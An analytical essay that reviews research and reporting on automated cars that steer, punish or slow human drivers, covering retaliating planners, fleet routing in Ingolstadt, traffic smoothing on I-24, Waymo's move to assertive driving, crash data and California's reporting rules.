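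A cautious car backed off the bridge whenever someone drove at it, and people soon noticed. Of the 18 participants who met only this car, 16 took the car's turn at least once, and all 16 did so again. Only 32% of this group called their own driving fair, while 91% said the car had behaved fairly.

The other 37 participants met a car that retaliated. If someone took its turn, it honked, and in the next round it drove onto the bridge and held the person up for 18 seconds. If the person then behaved well, it went back to cooperating. Cooper and colleagues computed the punishment with a leader-follower game in which the car can choose only policies that keep the driver's earnings at or below a limit θ, here 2 cents.

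Without that limit, the best policy for the car was to take the bridge first every time, whoever had right of way, so a planner that served only its own car would have bullied the driver. At the other extreme, the harshest possible punishment was to block the driver forever, which Cooper and colleagues rejected as inhumane.

Of the 31 people in this group who took the car's turn at least once, 14 never did it again, and most of the rest stopped within a few rounds. The difference from the cautious car was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). One participant wrote that "anything I gained by doing that was quickly lost in the next round". Even so, 85% of the group thought the car had behaved fairly.

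This car kept its influence by being easy to predict, unlike the drone and the long-term car, which kept theirs while being hard to predict. Cooper and colleagues noticed that without the horn, people did not understand why the car behaved as it did. The punishment protected a right that the participants recognised, and anyone could avoid it by waiting their turn. On most of the earlier questions, the punishment is easier to justify than a forced merge.

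The penalty was rather harsh. In the simplified game the researchers used to compute the policy, going first was worth only about 2 cents more to the driver than going second, while the punishment cost the driver at least 8 cents. The study also didn't include a car that simply refused to back off when it had right of way, which might have discouraged people just as well without any retaliation.

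Real roads would raise further problems. The car in the game always met the same person in the next round, but a robotaxi may never meet the same driver again, unless the company records number plates and shares them across its fleet. That would seriously intrude on privacy to save a few seconds. A car that stops on a bridge to punish one driver also holds up everyone behind them. A car can also misjudge who had right of way and punish somebody for driving correctly.

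### Whether pushy cars make people drive more aggressively

Sagheb and colleagues warn that people may become more aggressive if automated cars repeatedly merge in front of them. Their experiments support this only in part. Drivers learned to resist the car, but passing a car that keeps slowing you down is not necessarily aggressive. More importantly, the researchers did not record how participants treated anyone else afterwards, and a driver could become harder on automated cars without becoming harder on other people.

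Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that drivers often become more passive around a pushy car, at least at first. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) analysed how 50 drivers behaved when they met three kinds of automated car at an intersection in virtual reality. The human driver went first in 10 of 195 trials with a car that never yielded, 116 of 200 with a car that had learned from human drivers when to yield, and 151 of 199 with a car that always yielded.

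Few drivers got ahead of the car that never yields, partly because such a car will tend to go first. In one scenario, it cleared the intersection so quickly that drivers did not need to brake for it. They had to brake for the other two types when those went first. A consistently assertive car may therefore be less unpleasant to deal with than a hesitant one, though the analysis covers pedal use and not how people felt.

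Some drivers also become more careful when they notice that a car is aggressive. One participant in the study by Scarì and colleagues called the automated cars reckless, took much more care around them and let them go ahead. Others who noticed a difference reacted in other ways.

A pushy car can make the road more dangerous without making anyone more aggressive. *Game-theoretic Strategies in Mixed Traffic* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that aggressive automated cars in a simulator made people more passive when the two cars were travelling side by side, but the people's manoeuvres became riskier, with less time left before a possible collision. Drivers were more likely to exploit cautious automated cars.

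Saljoqi, Orsini and Rossi (2026) compared aggressive and cautious automated cars in a simulated highway study with 160 drivers. They measured time headway, the number of seconds between a driver and the car ahead, and compared it with time headway in traffic without automated cars.

| Share of automated cars in traffic | Drop in headway around aggressive cars | Drop in headway around cautious cars |
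|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11.1% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| 75% | 13.2% | 17.3% |

People followed the car ahead more closely around both pushy and cautious automated cars, and most closely around the cautious ones when automated cars made up at least half the traffic. Following closely may not be a sign of aggression. The drivers also kept a steadier speed relative to the car ahead, which suggests that some of them followed closely because the traffic had become smoother. If it is a sign of aggression, the automated cars' pushiness is not the main cause.

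People's reactions also depend on how they already drive. In *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026), 36 drivers shared a simulated road with defensive automated cars. As the share of these cars rose, aggressive drivers changed lanes with less room to spare and more often turned left without yielding. Moderate drivers became bolder only when changing lanes, and defensive drivers did not change significantly in either situation. An average over all drivers could hide such a change because it is concentrated among those who were already the most dangerous.

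There is less evidence from real roads, and it concerns ordinary automated cars, not pushy ones. In *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, a study for the US road safety agency, Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026) drove a research car along a fixed freeway route, sometimes making the car look self-driving. When it looked self-driving, other drivers stared at it for longer and generally took longer to pass it. There was no significant difference in cutting in or tailgating.

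Alhuraish and colleagues, by contrast, did find that drivers left shorter gaps when they cut in front of Waymo cars, which really were self-driving. The Waymo cars also slowed more in the two seconds after a cut-in, by a median of 2.42 km/h compared with 1.42 km/h for other cars. People may respond more to how a car drives than to how it looks, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this.

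The best support for the warning comes from research on human drivers. Steinbach, Kasha and colleagues (2025) conducted a survey for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. They found, in *Aggressive Driving and Road Rage*, that the strongest predictor of whether people often drove aggressively was how aggressively others drove in their area. AAA's *Aggression Behind the Wheel is Contagious* (2025) describes this as a self-perpetuating cycle, in which people meet hostility on the road with hostility.

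The survey relied on self-reports, and a link between neighbours' driving does not prove that they influence each other. Congestion or weak policing could make everyone in an area drive worse. We also don't know whether people would pick up bad habits from a machine as they might from each other. If they do, part of the harm from a pushy fleet would fall on people who never met one of its cars, and a courtesy term that covers only nearby drivers would not count that harm.

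## Cars that slow some drivers for the sake of traffic

The cars discussed so far mostly steer people for the sake of a passenger or an experimenter's chosen task. The same planners might instead relieve congestion by making a driver brake or change lanes. That driver would give up a few seconds to help everyone on the road, perhaps including themselves. This is a better reason to slow someone than a passenger's hurry, but only if traffic does improve, and it leaves open who gets to decide.

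### Sorting cars so that more of them fit on the road

Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, proposed using the 2016 planner to rearrange traffic. Automated cars that coordinate can drive close together, which engineers call platooning. An automated car behind a human driver has to leave a normal gap, so a road holds more cars when the automated ones follow one another.

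Let L be the length of a car, *h* the normal gap and *k* the shorter gap between two automated cars. Suppose a fraction α of the cars in a lane are automated. If they are in random order, the chance that a car and the one ahead of it are both automated is α², so each car takes up an average of

L + α²*k* + (1 − α²)*h*.

If all the automated cars are together, nearly every one of them follows another, and the average falls to

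L + α*k* + (1 − α)*h*.

Lazar and colleagues give an example with cars of length 4 and gaps of 30 and 11. When half the cars are automated, each car takes up an average of 29.25 in random order and 24.5 after sorting, so sorting fits about 19% more cars on the road. With these gaps, the gain is at most about 20%, whatever the share of automated cars.

To sort the traffic, the automated cars first move into their assigned lanes, relying on human drivers to brake where the gaps are small. They then clear human drivers out of any lane meant only for automated cars by slowing down in front of them until they get impatient and move to the right. Finally, the automated cars still in a mixed lane form groups, which can require getting more people to move. The paper's formulas imply that this step adds at most about 9% on a two-lane road with the same gaps.

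Everyone on a busy road could benefit. Lazar and colleagues use a standard formula in which congestion multiplies the travel time on an empty road by

1 + 0.15(*x*/*c*)⁴,

where *x* is the amount of traffic and *c* the road's capacity. On a trip that takes 30 minutes on an empty road, traffic equal to capacity adds 4.5 minutes. With 20% more capacity, it adds only about 2.2. A driver who lost half a minute while an automated car was pushing them out of a lane would still come out ahead, unlike the driver behind in the forced merge. But if the road is only half full, the extra capacity saves about nine seconds, and the same driver loses.

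The burden falls on human drivers who happen to be behind an automated car. They can stay in the lane and drive slowly, so the plan doesn't force them to move, but it pressures them by making it unpleasant to stay. The capacity calculation leaves out the time they lose and any risk from the extra lane changes. It also treats all lanes as equally good, although people may well mind giving up the left lane to automated cars.

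Lazar and colleagues tested the method with 20 simulated cars on two lanes. The capacity mostly fell between the values for random and sorted traffic. The "human" drivers were programs that followed a learned reward, and the paper acknowledges that differences between real people could have a large effect. For example, an impatient person might overtake on the right and move straight back in, which would undo the sorting.

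### Braking to move a driver into another lane

The driver who has to move can also be the one who is meant to benefit. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, simulated an automated car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) in the outer lane of a highway. The driver behind it wanted to go 25 (90 km/h). If the automated car only observed this driver, it would estimate their preferred speed as 20, because they could not go faster than the car in front.

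The automated car therefore alternated five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing, during which it chose the movements predicted to change its estimate the most. After 50 seconds, it estimated the driver's preferred speed at 23.6 metres per second, compared with 19.9 for a version that only watched.

If the estimate was above a cut-off of 23, the car tried to move the driver into the inner lane. It waited until they were approaching the widest gap there, then braked to block the driver, who changed lanes shortly afterwards and ended up going 20% faster. This made the cars already in the inner lane speed up and slow down, by a total of 15.7 metres per second per car on average. That is as much as slowing by 28 km/h once and speeding up again, though it may have consisted of many smaller adjustments.

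The driver's 20% gain is measured against driving slowly behind the automated car. If the outer lane was otherwise clear, the driver could have reached 90 km/h without changing lanes had the automated car not been there. The car might have done as much good by speeding up. Wang, Lyu and Dolan argue that signalling to drivers would not work because many stay in their lane unless something blocks them, but they did not test this.

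Their other example is easier to defend. A driver's lane is about to end, and the cars in the next lane are too close together for a person to merge. The automated car merges first, then slows down to open a gap for the driver behind it. This again slows other drivers in that lane, but probing reduces the disruption. A car that only watched estimated that the driver needed a gap of 109 metres, while one that probed estimated 48, much closer to the 42 metres that people typically leave at that speed on a real US highway. Because the smaller gap was enough, the other cars sped up and slowed down 38% less. These results also come from simulated drivers, who followed a standard formula and never changed their driving style.

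### Smoothing traffic on a real highway

Evidence from a real road suggests that one car can help many drivers, though with a gentler technique. In November 2022, researchers put 100 partly automated cars into traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes what one of them did during a morning rush hour. Dense traffic tends to form waves in which drivers speed up to close a gap and then have to brake. This car instead aimed for the steady speed traffic would have had without the waves, and braked as little as it safely could.

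The variance in speed was 50% lower over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car than ahead of it. The effect was strongest within the first 200 to 400 metres, and the waves reappeared after about 600 metres. The exact figure may not hold elsewhere, because it comes from one car on one morning, compared with the traffic in front of it. Steadier traffic should save fuel and reduce hard braking, but it does not necessarily get people to work sooner.

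The drivers behind this car gave up very little. They could not rush forward to close a gap, but if they had, they would probably have had to brake again soon afterwards. They also got the smoother ride themselves, whereas in the simulation by Wang, Lyu and Dolan, drivers in the next lane braked for someone else's benefit.

### A fleet that looks for its own quickest routes

A fleet can also affect other drivers through its choice of routes, without coming near them. Anastasia Psarou and three colleagues studied this in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (October 2026) by simulating 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt. Each simulated driver first spent 300 days choosing among four routes, until their habits settled. Automated cars then replaced 40% of the drivers and learned routes by trial and error over 10,000 simulated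 days.

When each automated car was trained to minimize only its own travel time, the remaining human drivers' trips took 1.7% longer than before the fleet arrived, or about 30 seconds more on a half-hour trip. The increase fell to 1.1% when training also penalized each car for the delay it caused, which economists call its marginal cost.

The researchers calculated a car's effect on other people's total travel time by rerunning the day without that car, keeping everyone else's routes and departure times the same, and adding up the changes in their travel times. In an invented example, an automated car, A, shares a main road with two other cars, B and C.

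| Car | Travel time with A on the main road | Travel time without A | Delay caused by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12 min | 11 min | 1 min |
| C | 15 min | 12 min | 3 min |

The marginal cost of A's trip is 4 minutes. Suppose A needs 10 minutes on the main road, or 10.3 on a side road where it delays nobody. A selfish car takes the main road. The car in the study minimised

its own travel time + β × its marginal cost,

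with a weight β of 0.1. For A, the main road then counts as 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 10.4, so it takes the side road. It loses 18 seconds and saves the others 4 minutes. This works like a courtesy term with an absent robot as the baseline, except that a time saving for one driver can cancel a delay to another.

| How the automated cars chose routes | Human drivers' trips | Automated cars' trips | All trips |
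|---|---|---|---|
| Own travel time only | 1.66% longer | 3.74% shorter | 0.50% shorter |
| All charged for delay | 1.06% longer | 3.79% shorter | 0.88% shorter |
| Only the 10% with most impact charged | 1.50% longer | 3.78% shorter | 0.61% shorter |

Even the selfish fleet reduced travel times overall, so the argument from total benefit would favour it even though it left human drivers worse off. Charging for delay was better for everyone, including the automated cars, though they gained only another 0.05 percentage points. Results varied between runs by about 0.7 points, so the safest conclusion is that considerate routing left the automated cars no worse off.

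Charging only some of the cars is unfair in a different way. The method needs an extra simulation for every charged car on every day, over four million in all, so Psarou and colleagues tried charging only those whose routes mattered most. When they charged the top 10%, those cars' trips became 0.18% longer than before the fleet arrived, while the other automated cars' trips became 4.21% shorter, so a passenger who knew this would want to ride in one of the uncharged cars.

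### When considerate routing backfires

Raising the weight the cars gave to other people's delay from 0.1 to 0.2 shortened human drivers' trips by only another 0.1 points, while the automated cars lost 1.3 points and traffic as a whole lost 0.5, leaving the total slightly below what the selfish fleet had achieved. At 0.5, the automated cars and traffic as a whole did worse too. A higher weight might seem fairer because a weight of 0.1 counts a minute of other people's delay as only six seconds of the car's own time.

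In the standard theory, if every driver fully counted the delay they cause other people, their separate choices would produce the lowest total travel time. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) explains that this guarantee disappears when only automated cars do so. An automated car may take a longer road to relieve a busy one, but human drivers then change their own routes in response, and total travel time can end up higher than before. In one of the paper's examples, it rose as the share of these automated cars grew from zero to about 5%. In other networks, it fell or stayed the same.

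Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, found a related problem on stretches of highway where an entrance and exit are close together. As the share of altruistic cars grew in their model, the total delay stayed flat for long stretches and fell only at certain thresholds. Human drivers take whichever lane is quicker, so a few altruistic cars may just swap places with them. A company with a small fleet can't assume, then, that a sacrifice by its passengers or the drivers around them will help traffic.

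The simulated people in Ingolstadt kept their old habits, though, so human reactions do not explain the result there. A more likely explanation is that the automated cars learned poorly. Each car's penalty adds up small changes in the trips of over a thousand vehicles, and these changes also depend on what the other automated cars are trying out. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, found that standard learning methods often failed to reach the best solution even in trivial cases. The lower performance at high weights may therefore reflect the training method more than how much consideration other drivers deserve.

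### Harm without influence

The researchers switched off the simulated people's learning when the fleet arrived, so people kept picking routes with the same probabilities whatever the automated cars did. Their trips took longer because the fleet had filled roads they used. They may have braked more in the heavier traffic, but this was a side effect, since it did not help the fleet. The fleet therefore harmed these drivers without influencing them in the strict sense.

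A car can therefore influence drivers without harming them, as when the car that opened a gap at the end of a lane left the driver behind it better off. Cars can also do harm without steering anyone. A regulator who looked only for steering would miss the selfish fleet in Ingolstadt, whose planners did not need to predict anyone's reaction. Checking only for delays would not be enough either, because a car could deceive people without slowing them down.

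On real roads, a routing fleet would probably influence people, since drivers who keep getting stuck try other routes. Suppose a fleet sent its cars down a popular street every morning until enough commuters gave up on it, then used the emptier street. It would be steering those commuters, even if no car cut in front of anyone. That example is hypothetical, but *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) simulated fleets with a range of aims, including making other people's delays as long as possible. Psarou, Akman and colleagues warn that fleets learning on real streets could destabilise traffic as people adapt to them, and call for tools to monitor and regulate the fleets' routes.

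### Who may steer traffic

Lazar and colleagues describe the best arrangement of cars as the one that a "social planner", an economist's term for an imaginary person who decides for everyone, would choose. Wang, He and Li suggest that a central authority could send automated cars their objectives. A private company that runs a fleet is not in a position to decide for everyone, and it has its own passengers to please.

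The case for letting a self-driving car slow other drivers is strongest when they are speeding. They have no right to exceed the limit, so holding them to it takes away nothing they are entitled to and may protect other people. A self-driving car that keeps to the limit in its own lane already holds anyone stuck behind it to that speed, and it needs no special permission to obey the law.

Deliberately moving in front of a speeder is harder to justify, because it may cause the kind of crash it is meant to prevent. The company could also be wrong about the speed limit, or not know that the driver is rushing someone to hospital. Engineers also disagree about what the public benefit is. The car that Sagheb and colleagues describe slows a fast driver down for safety, while the one that Wang, Lyu and Dolan simulated identifies fast drivers and helps them go faster. A fleet operator has no better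 claim to choose between these aims than any other road user.

Like an automated car that slows traffic, a speed bump slows people who never agreed to it. But drivers can see the bump in advance, it treats them all alike, and it does not save its owner travel time. A public body usually decides where to put it, and residents can ask for its removal. A traffic officer can single out one driver, as an automated car can, but the officer has legal powers, is identifiable, and has to answer for mistakes. Drivers can contest a ticket, but those whom a robotaxi has deliberately slowed may not realise there is anything to contest.

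Police in Colorado have slowed traffic in much the same way as these automated cars. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Speed Harmonization on I-70 Sunday* (2012) describes a pilot programme in which a police car led groups of vehicles down a mountain highway at 35 to 55 mph, and nobody was allowed to overtake it. This was meant to even out speeds, reduce crashes and delay the start of congestion. The department paced traffic only when around 1,900 to 2,400 vehicles an hour were using the road, because pacing slowed people needlessly when the road was quieter and did nothing when it was busier. It told drivers beforehand what would happen and why, reviewed the data after each run, and changed its road signs in response to public feedback.

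The department's *Initial Results are Positive for Rolling Speed Harmonization Test on I-70* reported that nearly everyone complied in an early test and that differences in speed shrank. But the department stopped pacing one Sunday after about two and a half hours because there was too much traffic for it to work, according to CBS News in *CDOT Once Again Calls Off I-70 Pace Car Program*. The National Motorists Association, a drivers' group, was sceptical of the whole idea in *Slowing Down to Speed Up* and noted that drivers had complained about the slower speeds. Drivers knew whom to complain to because the pacing was official, though that did not make it popular or guarantee that it worked.

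The Nashville test had public funding and ran in coordination with the state's transport department, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* and *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*. A transport department could reasonably give a private fleet similar authority for a specific purpose, such as smoothing traffic on a particular road at rush hour, and withdraw it if trips got longer. It should be much more reluctant to let the fleet single out individual drivers and push them into another lane, because the company would then be choosing which drivers bear a burden that others are spared.

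## Waymo's change from timid to assertive driving

Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, decided in 2025 that its cars had been too timid. For years, a Waymo that reached a stop sign at the same time as another car would wait for the other to go. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes a San Francisco passenger whose Waymo once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture, and who stopped taking Waymos downtown.

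SFist, drawing on the San Francisco Chronicle, reported that by June 2025 some Waymos had begun to roll forward at crosswalks once a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. Later that year, people saw them change lanes more boldly. Bindley said in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* that Waymos had also become more likely to go first at a four-way stop when they got there first.

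### What Waymo confirmed

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He confirmed that they now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, though witnesses described much more than this. He explained the crossing by saying that traffic rules can conflict, since drivers should not cross the line but should not obstruct traffic either.

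| Behaviour | Who reported it | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck | Waymo | Intended |
| Rolling forward as a pedestrian clears the crosswalk | A pedestrian and local press | Confirmed that it was trying out more human behaviour |
| Changing lanes without signalling | A reporter | Would not discuss particular violations |
| Making a U-turn despite a sign forbidding it | Two police officers | An operator apologised and promised to look into it |
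| Slowing but not stopping at an intersection | A resident, from a friend's account | The cars are designed to stop fully |

Bindley told NPR that Waymo says it never set out to make the cars bend rules. The sightings are good evidence that people noticed a change, but they don't show how often the cars behave this way. The cars were also not always polite before. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes a Washington Post columnist who recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past when he tried to use a marked crosswalk.

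Only some of the new behaviour is influence in the strict sense. A Waymo that goes first at a four-way stop gains time because another driver waits. One that startles a pedestrian by pulling away behind their back gains nothing from the fright, which is a side effect. Crossing a double line affects nobody if the oncoming lane is empty.

Ludwick said Waymo made the change because passive cars disrupt traffic and because it could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without more assertive cars. Other road users could share the first reason, but the second is mainly the company's own. Another Waymo manager, David Margines, argued that assertive cars are more predictable because they do what people expect of a human driver. Waymo's data suggested that the change had made the cars safer, though SFist had not seen the data.

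### What a timid car costs other people

A car that always waits also delays people who never chose to ride in it. Suppose a delivery truck blocks a lane for three minutes, and a robotaxi with four cars behind it doesn't cross the line to get past. If they all arrived together, the four drivers behind lose twelve minutes in total. Crossing the line might delay an oncoming driver by five seconds. Waymo's argument is fairly strong here because the manoeuvre helps several bystanders, unlike the forced merge that saved one passenger ten seconds.

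Robotaxis have blocked streets. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) quotes a January 2023 letter from San Francisco's transportation authority that described unplanned stops lasting from minutes to hours, many of them on streets with public transport or cycle routes. But more assertive driving would not prevent every blockage. When a power cut put out traffic signals in San Francisco in December 2025, months after the change, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more.

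An overcautious car can make the driver behind it brake as suddenly as a pushy one can. In 2023, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, after complaints about needless hard braking and several rear-end collisions. It closed the case after Cruise recalled the software. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites a TechCrunch investigation which found that test drivers for Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, had suffered sprains and whiplash. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that was not there.

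Some people also take advantage of a car that always stops. Carscoops' *Don't Play Chicken With A Tesla Cybercab* describes a video from September 2026 in which a man hides behind a pole and jumps out in front of one of Tesla's driverless taxis. The taxi stopped every time, and a Jeep stuck behind it had to change lanes. Assertive programming can't do much about this, because a car has to stop for a person in its path even if that person is there on purpose. It could help with milder cases, such as drivers who take a robotaxi's turn at a stop sign because they know it will wait.

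### What an assertive car costs them

Marc Schreiber was walking to the gym when a waiting Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed its front. He told Bindley that it took him off guard. The car may have calculated correctly that it would not hit him, but he could not check. The passenger who used to avoid Waymos downtown now likes how they drive there, though they sometimes pass so close to other cars that it alarms her, and people in those cars presumably notice too.

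A lane change without a signal is worse than a signaled one into the same-sized gap, because the driver behind may have to brake at the last moment. None of the witnesses measured how hard anyone braked, so it is unclear how often Waymo's bolder lane changes amount to forcing.

Assertive driving is easiest to defend when a Waymo just stops giving away its own turn, for example by going first at a four-way stop when it arrived first. But Bindley also describes one that took someone else's turn by setting off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting. The earlier argument from reciprocity seems to justify the first behavior but not the second, unless the fleet gives up its own turn about as often.

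NBC Bay Area reported in 2024 that about 30% of more than 200 complaints about the cars to California's Department of Motor Vehicles in the previous year raised safety concerns in crosswalks. This was well before the cars became more assertive. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that documented hundreds of incidents, including failures to yield to pedestrians. Waymo replied that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Neither set of complaints shows whether the new driving style made things worse.

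### When experts would let a car break a minor rule

The specialists Suryana and colleagues interviewed gave reasons on both sides. One pointed out that a car that took no risks might never move. Another thought that needless stops and excessive yielding disrupt traffic and frustrate other drivers, which is close to Ludwick's argument. But several valued obeying traffic law because it makes a car predictable and gives it a clear standard when the right action is uncertain. One considered it a matter of integrity to stop at a red light even with no hazard in sight.

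Both Waymo and these specialists therefore appeal to predictability, but they draw opposite conclusions. Where nearly everyone bends a rule, as when drivers go round a stopped truck, a car that follows the rule may surprise people more than one that breaks it. Schreiber, however, did not expect a Waymo to roll forward early at a crosswalk, even though human drivers often do, because his past experience with Waymos had led him to expect otherwise. Drivers behind the car may find the new style more predictable while pedestrians in front of it find it less so, at least until they get used to it.

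Suryana and colleagues would allow a car to depart from a rule in a safe, limited way when strict obedience would undermine something more important. Crossing a double line to pass a stopped truck can meet this test if the car can detect that the other lane is clear. An illegal U-turn that only shortens the trip does not, and it is hard to think of any value that would excuse failing to signal. One specialist added that a car should not appear threatening, so how a manoeuvre looks to other people may also matter.

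The interviews are better evidence of which reasons matter than of how much each should count. Most of the specialists were academics, and all were discussing hypothetical situations. One warned that cars should uphold the law where local habits are unsafe. On that view, a car's rolling stop is not justified just because San Franciscans do it too.

### Crash rates before and after the change

Waymo can reply that its cars crash much less often than human drivers. The best independent support is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The researchers reviewed crash reports and kept only crashes serious enough that a person would normally have reported them to the police. Waymo's own comparison is more recent and covers more driving.

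| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Crashes a person would normally report | 68% fewer | Not the main measure |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | Not given | 95% fewer |

The IIHS data end before the change in driving style. In San Francisco, where people later noticed the change most, the reduction was only 35%, compared with 76% in Phoenix. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the data are also limited because Waymo did not drive on freeways in those years and its cars are often empty, which leaves fewer people in them to get hurt.

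Waymo's published figures cover the change and show no sign that it caused more injuries. In May 2025, Waymo (2025) reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over its first 56.7 million miles, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By June 2026 the reductions were 95% and 93%. About four-fifths of the miles in the later figures came after the first 56.7 million, so a sharp rise in injuries would probably have shown up. This does not prove that assertive driving is safer, because Waymo also improved its software in other ways and expanded in cities with different driving conditions.

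A comparison with human drivers can also assume too much. In January 2026, a Waymo near a school in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, it was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child. The car had braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, and Waymo estimated that a human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The child was not seriously injured.

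Debes (2026), in *Recent accident just shows that Waymo vehicles drive too aggressively*, a letter from a retired accident investigator, objects that neither a human nor a robot should have been doing 17 mph there. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance. Here it fell by

17² − 6² = 253,

and the square root of 253 is 15.9. A car doing just under 16 mph would therefore have stopped in time if it had braked equally hard over the same distance. Debes recommends 10 mph when passing stopped cars. This is another dispute about the baseline. Waymo's comparison gives the human driver the same speed as the robot, so it cannot show whether the robot had chosen a reasonable speed.

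### What crash counts miss

Most of the harm from pushy merges doesn't appear in crash statistics. Suppose a hypothetical fleet makes 10,000 lane changes a day, and one in twenty makes the driver behind brake hard. That is 500 hard stops a day. If one in 100,000 of those stops ends in a crash, the fleet causes a crash about every 200 days, after making drivers brake hard 100,000 times. A fleet could therefore have an excellent crash record and still impose on people constantly.

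Some crashes caused by a merge would also be missing. Waymo counts a crash only if something touches the Waymo vehicle. If one of its cars cut in, the driver behind braked, and a third car ran into that driver, the crash would not count. This rule is reasonable because police records leave out human-driven cars that nobody touched, and counting such crashes only for Waymo would be unfair. But the comparison therefore omits this kind of harm for both Waymo and human drivers.

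Rear-end crashes, which might reveal sudden braking or tight merges, show the smallest improvement. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, against an expected 169 for human drivers. That is a reduction of 48%, compared with 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections. The totals do not separate crashes in which a Waymo stopped without good reason from those in which it was waiting properly at a red light when it was hit. Even a perfect driver can do little to avoid the second kind, so the smaller reduction is not in itself evidence of bad driving.

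Nuisance is also missing. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026) describes Santa Monica residents who complain about beeping at all hours as Waymos pull in to charge. Waymo and the city are suing each other over the charging sites. Although the beeping is a side effect, the neighbours are bystanders as much as the driver behind a merging car is.

### The data that would show the burden

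A fair test of assertive driving would measure how hard drivers brake after a robotaxi moves in front of them, how much time they lose, and how often pedestrians stop or step back. The same measurements for human drivers on the same streets would provide a baseline, and interviews could cover fright, which sensors miss. Waymo could probably supply much of this data, because its sensors already track other vehicles well enough to estimate how much their speed changes in a collision.

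Waymo's public safety figures include none of these measurements, and regulators do not require them. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new reports on hard braking. But the California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* covers only the automated car's own braking and what triggered it, so it has no place to record a robot cutting in and making a human driver brake.

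The reporting requirement is narrow in other ways. According to the California State Assembly, a braking event counts only if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second and decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The road's speed limit must also be at least 35 mph, which excludes slower city streets. Companies must report these events only for cars with a testing permit, so Waymo's commercial service is exempt.

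Near misses are no easier to study. Maxwell writes that Arizona legislators proposed a bill to make companies report them, but it failed. When NBC Bay Area asked Waymo in 2024 how often its cars had close calls, the company declined to answer. Alhuraish and colleagues used recordings from the cars for a different purpose, but outside researchers could also use them to measure the gaps that Waymos leave when they cut in front of other people.

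Surveys are another partial measure. In a University of California, Berkeley survey cited by the California State Assembly, 72.5% of riders trusted the safety of automated cars, compared with 51% of pedestrians and cyclists in San Francisco and 47% of other drivers. Riders chose to use the cars, so they probably trusted them more to begin with. Still, a company that listened only to its customers would get too favourable an impression of how its cars treat everyone else.

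California has made it easier to hold a company responsible when its car breaks a traffic law. When police stopped the Waymo that made the illegal U-turn in 2025, they could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. Under the new rules, they can send the company a notice, and the DMV can limit how many cars it runs, or where and how fast they drive. The notice carries no set penalty, and it requires an alleged violation, so there would be no official record of a merge that is legal but unpleasant for the driver behind.

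### When the person in the car chooses

Tesla lets the person in the car choose how hard the car presses other drivers by selecting a driving profile, and in October 2025 it added a profile called "Mad Max". Waymo sets its cars' general driving style centrally, so a passenger in a hurry can't choose a more assertive one.

There are reasons to let people choose how assertively an automated car drives. Human drivers already make this choice, and someone taking a sick child to hospital has a better reason to hurry than someone going shopping. Suryana and colleagues interviewed a specialist who thought that automated cars should adapt their driving style to each passenger's preferences. A privately owned Tesla also has a human driver who must supervise it, so a particular person is responsible for how it drives.

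But the person who chooses the profile saves time, while other people have to brake. This is like letting the passenger lower the weight *w* that the courteous planner puts on everyone else's inconvenience. The driver behind can't tell which profile is on, and an assertive one may stay on long after any emergency is over.

A manufacturer could let passengers choose freely among settings that are mostly their own business, such as how briskly the car accelerates on an empty road or which route it prefers. It could give them only a limited choice over settings that affect other people, such as how small a gap the car takes in front of someone else, and set the same limit in every driving profile on how much others have to brake. The manufacturer would then remain responsible for the worst that any profile could do, as it should, since it decides which profiles to offer.

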